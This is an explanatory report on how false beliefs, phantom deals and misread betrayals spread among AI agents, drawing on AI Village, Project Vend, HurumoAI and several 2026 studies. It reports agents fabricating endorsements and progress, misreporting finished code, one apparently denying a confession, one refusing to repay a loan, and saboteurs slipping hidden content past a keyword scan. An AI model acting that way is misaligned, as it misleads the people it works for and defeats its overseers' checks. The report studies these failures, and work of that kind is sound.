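In Jamshidi's networks of six agents, errors shrank slightly or stayed level without planted false claims, but grew by 28% when one compromised agent injected them in the first round. Neither result shows how a single agent would have performed.

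A hallucinated contact list falls somewhere between the two. Nobody planted it to mislead, but a model's training can't show whether the list exists. An agent can draw on its own knowledge to revise a colleague's text about photosynthesis, but it has no relevant knowledge for revising a colleague's plan to email 93 people unless it opens the folder.

### How team structure affects errors

Groups often use more computing power than single agents, which makes comparisons unfair. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and groups the same total token budget in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT. They tested nine models, most of them from 2025, on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software engineering and web browsing.

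There were four kinds of group. "Independent" agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. "Decentralized" agents debated with one another, "centralized" agents reported to a coordinator, and "hybrid" groups had both a coordinator and direct messages between the other agents. The failure ratios in the table are calculated from the success rates.

| Structure | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Turns per task | "Error amplification" |
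| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate of "error amplification", a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues based it on the text the agents produced while working. They put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. A single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so even a group that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

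The figure isn't evidence that false beliefs spread between agents, either, since the independent agents exchanged no messages. The independent agents did worst because nobody compared their results. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the groups, error amplification on its own didn't significantly predict success.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a group with a coordinator, because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent at planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 34.6% for the best kind of group and 17.0% for the worst.

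Groups with a coordinator also forgot less, failing to use information they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. This supports dividing up the checking. There was less support for mixing models. In a small test on web browsing, mixed groups with a coordinator were 12.6 percentage points less accurate than groups of only the stronger model, though mixed groups that debated were 2 points more accurate.

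*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also gave single agents and groups equal thinking budgets, and the single agents matched or beat the groups on questions that required combining several facts. It attributes this partly to agents losing information when they pass it on in messages.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents helped less once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, so stronger models may gain less from working in groups. But neither study planted a false claim and tracked it, so their results concern mistakes in general.

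### Single agents and groups in the AI Village

AI Village's staff have run a few experiments in which one agent pursued a goal that the whole Village had worked on. Tekofsky reports that the single agents were typically about as effective as the group. The group had several times as many agents, so most of the additional agents' work seems to have achieved little.

Shared false beliefs are one possible reason. Each of the four agents lost more than eight hours to the 93-person mailing list, over 32 hours in total, when a single agent would have lost eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces also led other agents to doubt their own computers. A simpler explanation is that agents tended to become less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks, and one agent may be enough to do those.

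Sharing information also helped some agents. In a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have on their own. When the staff repeated the contest without a group chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried. Agents' willingness to follow a colleague can therefore spread useful discoveries as well as false beliefs. An agent that switched games soon found out whether it could win, but an agent that believed in the mailing list could plan for days before it needed to open the list.

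Agents did better as newer models came out during 2025. Early in the year, agents made up resources that didn't exist, abandoned their goals or gave up. By winter, they were more truthful and kept working through setbacks. Gemini 3 Pro didn't show the despair its predecessor had shown. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8.

The tournament is a fairly direct comparison, because both models took part in the same event. The broader comparison between early and late 2025 is less clear, because the staff also changed the Village's rules, hours, size and goals over that period. Early agents sometimes believed they were human, but newer models had odd beliefs too. By December, Gemini 3 Pro was describing its work in the Village as a simulation.

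Better models should produce fewer false claims, but larger groups can cancel some of the gain. If the chance of a false claim fell from 2% to 0.5% per agent per session, the chance that a group of ten produced at least one would fall from 18% to 5%. At the lower rate, the chance would be 13% for a group of 27 agents, the number Kozobarich counted in 2026.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

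A fair test would give a single agent and groups of agents the same model, task, total number of actions and false claim. For example, researchers could ask agents to invite people to an event and give them 400 actions in total. The shared folder would contain some real contacts, but one agent's memory file would include the false claim that the folder also contained a list of 93 volunteers.

| Condition | Agents | Actions per agent | Communication |
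| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1 | 400 | None |
| Separate agents | 4 | 100 | None |
| Group chat | 4 | 100 | Everyone reads everything |
| Coordinator | 4 | 100 | Only through the coordinator |

Comparing the separate agents with a single agent would show the effect of dividing the work, and comparing them with the group chat would show the effect of communication. If agents become more confused because they confirm one another's claims, the group chat should do worse than the separate agents.

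Researchers would also have to control how often agents rewrite their memories. At 40 actions per session, the single agent would go through ten sessions and each agent in the group only two or three, so the single agent would have more chances to drop expressions of doubt from its notes. One solution is to have every agent rewrite its memory the same number of times.

Researchers should record both how long the false belief lasts and how many actions it wastes, because a group can discover a mistake sooner than a single agent and still waste more actions. Suppose a single agent wastes 60 actions before it opens the folder, while each agent in a group of four wastes 20. The group discovers the mistake after a third as many actions per agent, but it wastes 80 actions in total. As Rodrigues's correction shows, researchers should also count adoptions of the claim, not mentions of it.

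If the false belief lasted to the end in 30% of single-agent runs and 45% of group-chat runs, the test would need about 160 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents that read one another's messages don't make independent mistakes.

A second set of runs without the planted claim would show how often agents invent false claims themselves. If a group's false beliefs last twice as long as a single agent's but arise half as often, the group may spend no more time holding false beliefs than the single agent does.

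## Phantom resources, endorsements and deals

Agents eventually act on their beliefs, such as by emailing the people on a list, mentioning an endorsement to the next charity or leaving half a task to a partner. If the list, endorsement or partner's promise never existed, the consequences depend partly on whether the agents can supply what is missing.

A phantom deal is an agreement that agents act on although at least one supposed party never made it. Agents can sometimes make such a deal real by acting on it. If two agents both falsely remember agreeing to build a web page together on Monday, both may turn up and build it. If only one of them remembers the deal, or they remember different days, an agent turns up alone and its partner seems to have broken a promise.

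If the deal is with someone outside the group, such as a charity, the agents can't make it real by agreeing with one another that it exists. Any plan that depends on the charity doing its part will fail. The same is true of a phone, a budget or a mailing list that doesn't exist.

### When to rely on a partner

A simple game shows when an agent should rely on a remembered deal. Agents A and B each choose between joint work and working alone. Joint work gives each of them 4 points if both turn up, but an agent that turns up without its partner gets 0. Working alone gives an agent 3 points whatever the other does.

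Let $p$ be the probability, in A's view, that B will turn up. Relying on the deal is better for A than working alone if:

$$4p + 0(1-p) > 3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.75$$

The table assumes that an agent that remembers a deal is confident enough to rely on it.

| What the agents remember | A's points | B's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither remembers a deal | 3 | 3 |
| Both remember the same deal | 4 | 4 |
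| Only A remembers a deal | 0 | 3 |
| A remembers Monday, B remembers Tuesday | 0 | 0 |

Two agents with the same false memory do better than two agents that correctly remember no deal. When only A remembers a deal, A loses 3 points and B loses nothing, so B may not notice a problem. Agents that remember different days do worst, and each has a note that the other should have been there.

To estimate $p$, agent A has to consider how its note could be wrong:

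$$p = gk + (1-g)s$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the note records a real deal, $k$ is the probability that B keeps a real deal, and $s$ is the probability that B turns up because it has the same false memory. Suppose $g$ is 0.8 and $k$ is 0.9. If B is unlikely to share a false memory, with $s$ at 0.1, then $p$ is 0.74 and A should work alone. If both agents copy their notes from the same meeting summary, $s$ might be 0.5. Then $p$ is 0.82, and A should rely on the deal. A false memory of a deal is therefore safer to act on when both agents copied it than when only A has it. Sharing a false belief in a mailing list has no such benefit, because the list still doesn't exist.

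Dropping a hedge from a message can change an agent's decision. Suppose B writes that it can probably help on Monday, and B turns up 60% of the time after such messages. A should work alone, because that earns 3 points and relying on B earns an average of 2.4. But if A saves the message in its memory file as "B is helping on Monday", it may rely on B.

Agent A could also ask B about the deal first and choose based on the answer. With $p$ at 0.74, this earns an average of 3.74 points if B answers truthfully and does what it says. But an agreeable B might confirm a deal that it has no record of. Its answer creates the deal if B then turns up, but otherwise only makes A more confident that B will come.

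### Promises and bargains between agents

The clearest controlled evidence of agents relying on missing work comes from programming. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same software. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message its partner but not see the partner's files. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested the result. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

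In one failure, an agent promised to add a check at specific lines of the program and later reported that it had done so. Its partner had no way to look for the code and built on that report, but the merged program didn't contain the check. The phantom was the finished code, not the deal, since the agent had made the promise.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised. In a larger share, 42%, one agent clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions.

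Agents can also hold different versions of a deal. Another pair agreed on which lines each would edit, and their edits didn't collide. But they never discussed which values their code should use, and the task failed. Each agent could reasonably have believed that the deal covered everything. *AECP* (2026) proposes a communication protocol for coding agents and addresses such failures by checking each agent's code against its recorded commitments.

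There is less evidence about phantom agreements between agents that negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) examined 30 negotiations with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The software that recorded the outcomes found no agreement in three of them. In two, the agents had reached a deal, but the software missed it because they hadn't written "ACCEPT" in the required form. In the third, an agent had "accepted" its own counter-proposal, and it might later read that message as proof of a deal. The other two cases show that an official record can also be wrong.

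Newer models can also announce deals that never take effect. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents in which one wrote "Deal, I accept $55", although the item was worth only $41.40 to the buyer. A safeguard blocked the trade, and both agents got nothing. An agent that saved the conversation but not the outcome would remember a sale that never happened.

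*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models that negotiated on a person's behalf and checked whether the agent asked that person to approve an amount the other side hadn't offered. An agent might do this because it has invented an offer or because it is asking permission to propose the amount itself. The measure counts both cases, so it can't show how often agents invent offers.

Agents can make many real deals when a system records the deals and people honour them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with the employee's dog. The colleague's agent made up details, such as having just moved house, but the outing still took place because the agreement didn't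 depend on them.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the same market, in which agents also reached agreements but nobody exchanged anything. The deals in one version were real only because the organisers chose to honour them.

### The 93-person mailing list

The Village's agents spent May and June 2025 trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They needed a venue, money and guests, and o3 invented resources for all three.

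The false beliefs began with an imaginary budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with a venue by email and learned that hiring it would cost $7,500, more than that budget allowed. On the day of the event, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the group's funds and found that it had none.

o3 also insisted that it had a phone and that the team could rely on it to call venues. The agents had no way to speak or listen on a call. Claude Opus 4 recognised that it couldn't phone anyone, and Sonnet asked the staff to do it. A viewer volunteered, then pointed out that the agents could book online. The phone seems to have misled the group less than the mailing list did, perhaps because a call either takes place or it doesn't. A search for a lost file can always continue.

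The mailing list came next, along with an "alumni Slack", a chat workspace that o3 had also made up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, which made it look as though the list had existed and its contents had gone missing. o3 then reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there, according to the Claude-written timeline from AI Digest. A program calculates a hash, a string of characters, from a file's contents, so reporting one implies having the file, and another agent would need the file to check it.

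All four agents searched for the file for two hours a day over four days. Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement for spreading the belief to every agent. They kept looking even though several humans told them repeatedly that the file had never existed.

Failed searches should have weakened the belief, but only gradually. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a list exists, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The odds that it exists start at 19 to 1, and each failed search halves them. The probability is still 54% after four failures and falls to 7% after eight. Four agents that shared their results would need only two searches each to reach 7%, but they would have to look in different places, because searching the same folder again adds little evidence.

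Opus eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from the addresses in its mailbox. The new list contained the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venue contacts, and o3 later added some media outlets. These lists couldn't supply the 93 guests the agents had been counting on.

According to AI Digest, the agents accepted after four days that the original list had never existed, but some form of the belief may have lasted longer. The timeline shows them referring to the list on day 63 of the Village. On day 73, a staff member was still telling them that they had lost no sign-ups, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the loss before they all recorded it in their memories.

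Meanwhile, people had been signing up through a real form. Two days before the event, the agents believed they had no confirmed guests. Opus then opened the form and found eight replies. Twenty-three people came to the event.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

Unlike the mailing list, the Village's best-known false endorsement started from real emails. In late 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it.

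Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the agents down. Opus 4.1 understood its reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 recognized that Heifer had declined but reasoned that the reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it, and that this gave them "social proof".

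A polite refusal doesn't show that anyone opened the tool. But the other agents had not received Sonnet's email, and they adopted its interpretation. Kozobarich reports that the supposed validation went into memory as something to include in all future outreach. The claim then grew over dozens of emails:

| Agent | What it told people about Heifer |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested its loading speed. |
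| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in another email | A senior director had tested the tool. |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were starting to use it. |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had adopted the tool and highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes. |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. |

Some of these claims attached the wrong name to a true detail. For example, o3 was the agent that had tested the loading speed. Other details had no apparent source, such as the claim in one email that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

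Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling case because its memory contained both the rejection and the endorsement. AI Village suggests "doublethink", in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing. But the two notes didn't strictly contradict each other at first, since a charity can decline to work with someone and still think well of their tool. Opus 4.1 also had no reason to doubt Sonnet's account of an email it hadn't seen. This explains why it repeated the word "validated", but not "deploying globally", which contradicted the rejection in its own memory and went beyond anything Sonnet had first reported.

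The agents probably would have exaggerated in the poverty campaign even without Sonnet's mistake, because they also exaggerated in their next email campaign, which had no false endorsement to build on. In that campaign they promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. Most of them began accurately and started making things up after five to ten emails. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game nationwide, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers used it every day, and Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials. The group's influence is clearest in the poverty campaign, where the agents chose the same charity and the same supposed validation.

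GPT-5 sent only seven emails, but they included similar made-up claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful.

People outside the Village did little to correct the agents. Of about 300 emails from the two campaigns, only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The charities that did receive one had no easy way to know what Heifer thought of the tool. A false endorsement is also harder for an agent to notice than an absent partner, because the only result may be an unanswered email, and honest emails go unanswered too. The Village's staff discovered the false claims and told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

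### Meetings and contracts that never happened

A single agent can also falsely remember dealings with another party. In early 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office under the name Claudius. Andon's staff restocked the shelves. On 31 March, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee said that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

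Futurism reports that an Andon co-founder told Claudius it had hallucinated a phone call and that the company had no main office. Claudius insisted that it had gone to the office in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series, for the signing of the companies' first contract.

Claudius and Andon did have a working arrangement, so the invented meeting and signing were false details about a real relationship. This can make a phantom deal hard to settle, because Andon was still supposed to restock the shop even if it denied the phone call.

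For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. This false belief was about the outside world, so the payments couldn't have arrived even if Claudius and its customers had all agreed that the account was real.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, says the shop did better with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, but some phantom achievements remained. Claudius had a new AI manager, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. After the two chatted through the night, the manager announced an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" and Claudius confirmed it. By the time of the report, the business had machines in three cities on two continents. Claudius also believed, without evidence, an employee's claim that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for a particular name for the manager. It then announced that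 a different employee had been elected the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

The shop also provides some evidence about invented deadlines. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer product requests immediately with a low price and an over-optimistic delivery time. In the second, Anthropic made it research both before answering, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. There is little evidence on how often agents invent deadlines elsewhere. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) counts invented deadlines in customer service conversations, but groups them with invented fees, procedures and system limitations.

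### A company with invented progress

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, in the summer of 2025 and staffed it with AI agents. Each had a memory document that recorded its conversations. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalls asking the chief executive, an agent called Kyle Law, about its background. Kyle made up a Stanford education and jobs at two earlier start-ups. These claims went into its memory document, and Kyle repeated them whenever the subject came up.

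The agents invented progress in the same way. One phoned Ratliff to report user testing with 200 users, which had never happened. According to R&D World, Kyle also claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment when it had raised nothing. Ratliff's rough impression, given in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, is that about 10% of what the agents said was made up. But the company had also built a working app with real users, so Ratliff couldn't dismiss every report of success.

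Outsiders could add false memories too. If a stranger mentioned a trip they had supposedly taken with an agent, the agent would play along, describe where they had eaten and save the trip to its memory. A stranger could presumably plant a deal the same way, such as by thanking an agent for a discount it had never offered.

Ratliff had instructed the agents to play employees of a start-up, which may have encouraged them to invent lives to fit the role. Ratliff also warns that small changes to a prompt can strongly affect how agents behave, and that Anthropic hasn't published the full prompt for its shop. The amount of invention in either business may therefore reflect the role an agent was playing as much as the model.

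Ratliff's agents also came close to arranging a company offsite that nobody had decided to hold. After he joked about one, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down. If they had booked a venue, the imaginary offsite would have become a real event.

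## How accidents and lapses of memory come to be read as betrayal

When an agent turns up for joint work and its partner doesn't, the partner may have deliberately broken a promise. It may also have forgotten the promise, never made it or run into a technical fault. The waiting agent sees the same empty document in every case, so it can mistake an accident, a memory lapse or a misunderstanding for a deliberate breach. This mistake is a misattributed betrayal.

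A group can turn this mistake into a lasting accusation in five steps, shown here with an invented example:

1. **An unexplained event.** Agent B doesn't turn up on Monday.
2. **A hostile explanation.** Agent A tells the group that B abandoned the work.
3. **A confirmation.** Agent C replies that B was indeed missing, which is true but doesn't show why.
4. **A label in memory.** Agent A writes "B breaks its promises" in its memory file and leaves out what happened on Monday.
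5. **A biased reading of later events.** When B next answers a message late, A counts the delay as a second betrayal.

Accusations can continue to accumulate after that. Suppose reliable and unreliable partners both answer late 30% of the time. A late answer is then no evidence of whether B is reliable, but if A records each one as another betrayal, it will soon have a long list. To any agent that reads the list, B will appear to have betrayed A many times.

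### A loan on a prediction market

In August 2026, each Village agent had its own task. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on finance and placed bets on Manifold Markets, a prediction-market website with its own currency, mana. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter on Substack, and GLM-5.2 looked after the other agents' well-being. floomf2653 used the Village's public recordings to reconstruct how the agents came to see a debt as an attack.

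Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana from a Manifold user called Bayesian, and the loan was due on 7 August. The model also held bets on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, and had hallucinated that Sinner had won two Grand Slam titles. By 11:51 a.m. on 6 August, it had reasoned that it couldn't easily turn its bets into cash and should consider selling the Sinner ones, even at a loss. At that point it apparently still meant to repay.

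At about 1:55 p.m., Opus 4.5 wrote to three Manifold users, aydi, eternal and crthpl, about the planned sale and asked them to send money. Right afterwards, someone broke into Opus 4.6's account and sent most of its mana away. Opus 4.5 warned the three users not to send anything.

Half an hour later, crthpl asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to Bayesian. Opus 4.5 passed the request on to the agents' group chat and also to aydi. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message, which was sensible so soon after a break-in, and said crthpl could email it directly. Opus 4.5 forwarded this answer to eternal and crthpl but not to aydi, so Opus 4.5's conversation with aydi contained the request to pay Bayesian but not the refusal.

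After the break-in, GLM-5.2 had begun watching Opus 4.6's public messages on Manifold. At 3:12 p.m., crthpl repeated the request there. Opus 4.6 had asked for direct contact, which this was, although not by email. But GLM-5.2 interpreted the message as a manipulator switching channels to repeat a demand that Opus 4.6 had already refused. At 3:16, it posted a "security flag" in the group chat and counted the message as instance 58 of "Pattern 14", a category the agents used for attempts to manipulate them.

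At 3:24, GLM-5.2 read messages from Bayesian, who used the word "scam", and from a third user. It told the group that this was a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". The loan was due the next day, which gave the three people a simpler reason to write similar things that afternoon. Most users who wrote to Opus 4.6 about the debt had a financial stake in its repayment.

At 3:57, Opus 4.6 edited its memory file, replacing an instruction to ignore all spam with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". Under the old instruction it could still consider a creditor's reminder, which isn't spam, but the new one covered almost anything a person might write about the loan. Users later suggested ways for Opus 4.6 to make a profit by repaying, and the agents treated those messages as part of the campaign too.

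### The impersonation that never happened

At 9:42 the next morning, Opus 4.5 found a message from aydi offering to top up Opus 4.6's account so it could repay the loan. Opus 4.5 suspected another Pattern 14 attempt. It looked back through the conversation and found its own messages from the day before, including the request to send everything to Bayesian. "I don't remember sending those specific messages," it reasoned, and it began to wonder whether someone had hacked it.

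Opus 4.5 had passed the request on before the agents settled on the story of a pressure campaign. That story made the message look like the work of an enemy. The conversation would have made more sense if Opus 4.5 had also sent aydi the refusal.

Its failure to remember the messages was very weak evidence of a hack. Suppose an agent's memory file preserves only 5% of the individual messages it sends. If the agent sent a particular message, there is a 95% chance that it has no memory of it, and if someone else sent the message, the chance is 100%. The absence of a memory therefore multiplies the odds of an impersonator by only:

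$$\frac{1.00}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

If the odds were 1 in 1,000 before, they are still only about 1 in 950. People are right to be alarmed when they find letters in their own handwriting that they don't remember writing, but an agent in the Village should expect this to happen all the time.

GLM-5.2 accepted the claim of impersonation, which fitted the pattern it was already tracking, when it might have corrected the mistake. floomf2653 argues that Opus 4.5 needed a wellness intervention like the one the agents had held for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it misread its trouble with interfaces as a threat. A draft post by three of the agents listed the supposed impersonation as instance 66. The count had risen by eight since the previous afternoon's warning, and at least one of the new instances had never happened.

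Agents can also use circular reasoning to confirm an identity. Kozobarich describes a test in *Agents of Chaos*, a paper on tool-using agents, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. Both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker could have compromised, and then treated their agreement as a second check. This method would have failed if the sign had been false.

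### What was real and what was not

According to floomf2653, someone had taken over an account, and some of the messages that followed were clearly malicious. But the agents mistakenly treated all of those messages as part of the same attack.

| What the agents believed | What floomf2653 found |
| --- | --- |
| Someone attacked Opus 4.6's account. | True, although people later classed the break-in as "white hat" hacking, which normally means hacking to expose a weakness and not to steal. |
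| The messages about the loan were a coordinated, hostile campaign. | Some were hostile. Many came from people who simply wanted Opus 4.6 to keep its word, and any coordination seemed to have arisen spontaneously. |
| Someone impersonated or hacked Opus 4.5. | False. Opus 4.5 had sent the messages itself. |
| Manifold users refilled the account out of kindness after the break-in. | Misleading. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and the users were paying to tell Opus 4.6 to repay. One sent 5,000 mana and asked Opus 4.6 to put it towards the loan. |

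The last row shows that agents can reinterpret the same events to suit a different story. The agents classed the payments as pressure while they were arriving, but later described them in a draft post as a community's spontaneous effort to repair the damage. Neither version mentioned the request that came with the money.

This account comes from a single outside observer, floomf2653, and contradicts the agents' own post about the impersonation. The time codes in its links to the recordings match the times it gives to within about a minute, except for one that floomf2653 marks as approximate. They also show that GLM-5.2's monitoring took place on 6 August, not 5 August as one passage says. The time codes therefore support the order of events, but they can't confirm floomf2653's interpretation of the agents' reasoning.

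### Why Opus 4.6 refused to repay

At 12:07 p.m. on 7 August, Opus 4.6 announced that it would not send Bayesian any mana, even if aydi gave it the full amount. floomf2653 traces the decision to the break-in, GLM-5.2's warnings and the new line in memory. The timing fits this explanation. Opus 4.6 was looking for ways to raise money before the break-in, and by the time GLM-5.2 announced the campaign, it had still sent Bayesian 100 mana as a part payment. After it changed its memory, no argument for repaying had any effect.

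Opus 4.6 gave a different reason, saying that sending 5,150 mana would "gut" its balance and contradict its goal. The gifts had brought its balance to just over 5,800 mana by that morning, so repaying would have taken almost 90% of it. An agent whose task is to make money might refuse to pay that much even if it didn't believe there was any campaign.

But this reason doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 rejected aydi's offer. If aydi had supplied the full 5,150 mana, Opus 4.6 could have repaid the loan and been no poorer than before. Perhaps it thought of any gift as its own money once received, or perhaps the cost wasn't what was stopping it. The real events happened only once, so replaying the afternoon several times with and without GLM-5.2's warnings would help separate the two explanations.

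The agents had accused people of a betrayal that mostly hadn't happened. Whatever the reason, Opus 4.6 then broke a promise to its lenders, which gave them a genuine grievance.

### A game with real saboteurs

In another Village project, the agents knew that some of them were probably plotting against the rest, whereas Opus 4.6 and its colleagues had to decide whether anyone was. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how 12 agents, running on models from 2025 and early 2026, built a role-playing video game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day and had to slip a recognisable reference to an egg into the game.

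The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude suspects for the rest of the day. If the die had six sides, the group would have averaged two saboteurs a day, with none on about one day in nine.

The threat of sabotage was real. Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg into the game unnoticed on their second attempt. The agents were scanning new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 drew a shape instead of using any. Four other saboteurs were caught, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its plan in the group chat.

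### The code in the whitespace

GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems kept it quiet on the first day, and the other agents grew suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined a badly indented script that GPT-5 had written. The script didn't mention eggs, so DeepSeek turned the irregular spaces into the letters E and G. Kozobarich reports that this produced the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, which DeepSeek presented as a possible hidden signature. Every other agent went along with it, and the group voted out GPT-5, which apologised.

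The string does contain the word "EGG", twice. But almost any string of this kind would. There are $2^{14}$, or 16,384, ways to write 14 letters using only E and G. Only 1,596 of them don't contain "EGG" anywhere, so the chance that a random string contains it at least once is:

$$1-\frac{1596}{16384} \approx 0.90$$

A random string of this length contains "EGG" 1.5 times on average, so finding it twice is unremarkable. DeepSeek could also have swapped the two letters, which would have given GEEGGGEGGEEGGE, a string that contains "EGG" three times.

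DeepSeek also chose where to look and how to turn spaces into letters, which gave it many chances to find something. A colleague could have tested the method on a script by an agent that nobody suspected. If that script had also produced an "EGG", the finding would no longer have counted against GPT-5. The other agents' votes added no evidence, because they were based on the same string.

### A technical fault and a denied confession

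Claude Code, another agent in the game, had a technical failure, and the group voted it out. The next day, a member of the Village's staff explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand.

That decision made little difference to the game, because a vote excluded an agent for only one day. The damage came later, when one agent wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The vote had already expired, but the agent's memory now held a false statement about a colleague's honesty, without the staff's explanation.

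With Sonnet 4.5, the group made the opposite mistake. Sonnet admitted in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one and was a saboteur. Opus 4.5 noticed at once, but Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs. Sonnet replied, "Internal memory ≠ chat messages," saying that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

Private memory and chat are different, but the confession was in the chat. Some agents looked for the message and couldn't find it, and others began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information", although its information was correct. In November 2025, it had given up a true account about the comment on its blog in the same way.

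Sonnet may have been lying, which a saboteur was allowed to do, or it may have forgotten what it had posted. Either way, the group convicted an innocent agent because of an imaginary code and dropped a correct accusation that it could have proved. The evidence doesn't explain why the two cases ended differently, but how confidently the agents spoke might. DeepSeek was sure of its discovery and GPT-5 apologised, while Sonnet flatly denied everything. Two incidents are too few to establish this, but it fits the finding that models often give up correct answers when others confidently contradict them.

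### How possible sabotage changes the meaning of an error

An agent that suspects a colleague after a coding mistake may be rational. The probability that the mistake was sabotage depends on how common sabotage is. Suppose a saboteur has a 60% chance of writing an odd piece of code in a given task, while an innocent agent has a 20% chance. Each odd piece of code then triples the odds that its author is a saboteur. The table compares the game, assuming a six-sided die, with an invented ordinary team where one agent in a thousand is a saboteur.

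| Odd pieces of code | Chance of sabotage in an ordinary team | Chance of sabotage in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 17% |
| One | 0.3% | 38% |
| Three | 2.6% | 84% |

An agent that writes three odd pieces of code looks guilty in the game, but in an ordinary team it is almost certainly innocent, and a colleague should help it fix them.

The calculation treats the three as separate pieces of evidence, but often they aren't. If a single technical fault produced all of them, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance of sabotage in the game is 38%. A fault of this kind caused GPT-5's silence on the first day. An agent that didn't know about the technical problems could have counted every missed message as a new reason for suspicion.

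The result also depends on how often the suspect makes innocent mistakes. AI Village found that older models were often clumsy. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated a die roll, for example, and Gemini 2.5 bungled a code review. More competent agents could take such mistakes for sabotage. Suppose a clumsy agent writes odd code 60% of the time even when it is innocent, as often as a saboteur would. Its odd code is then no evidence against it, so the chance that it is a saboteur stays at 17% however much odd code it writes.

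The more competent models made fewer mistakes and did more to hide what they had done. If a skilled saboteur writes cleaner code than an innocent agent, a group that treats errors as evidence of sabotage will tend to accuse the innocent agent and miss the saboteur.

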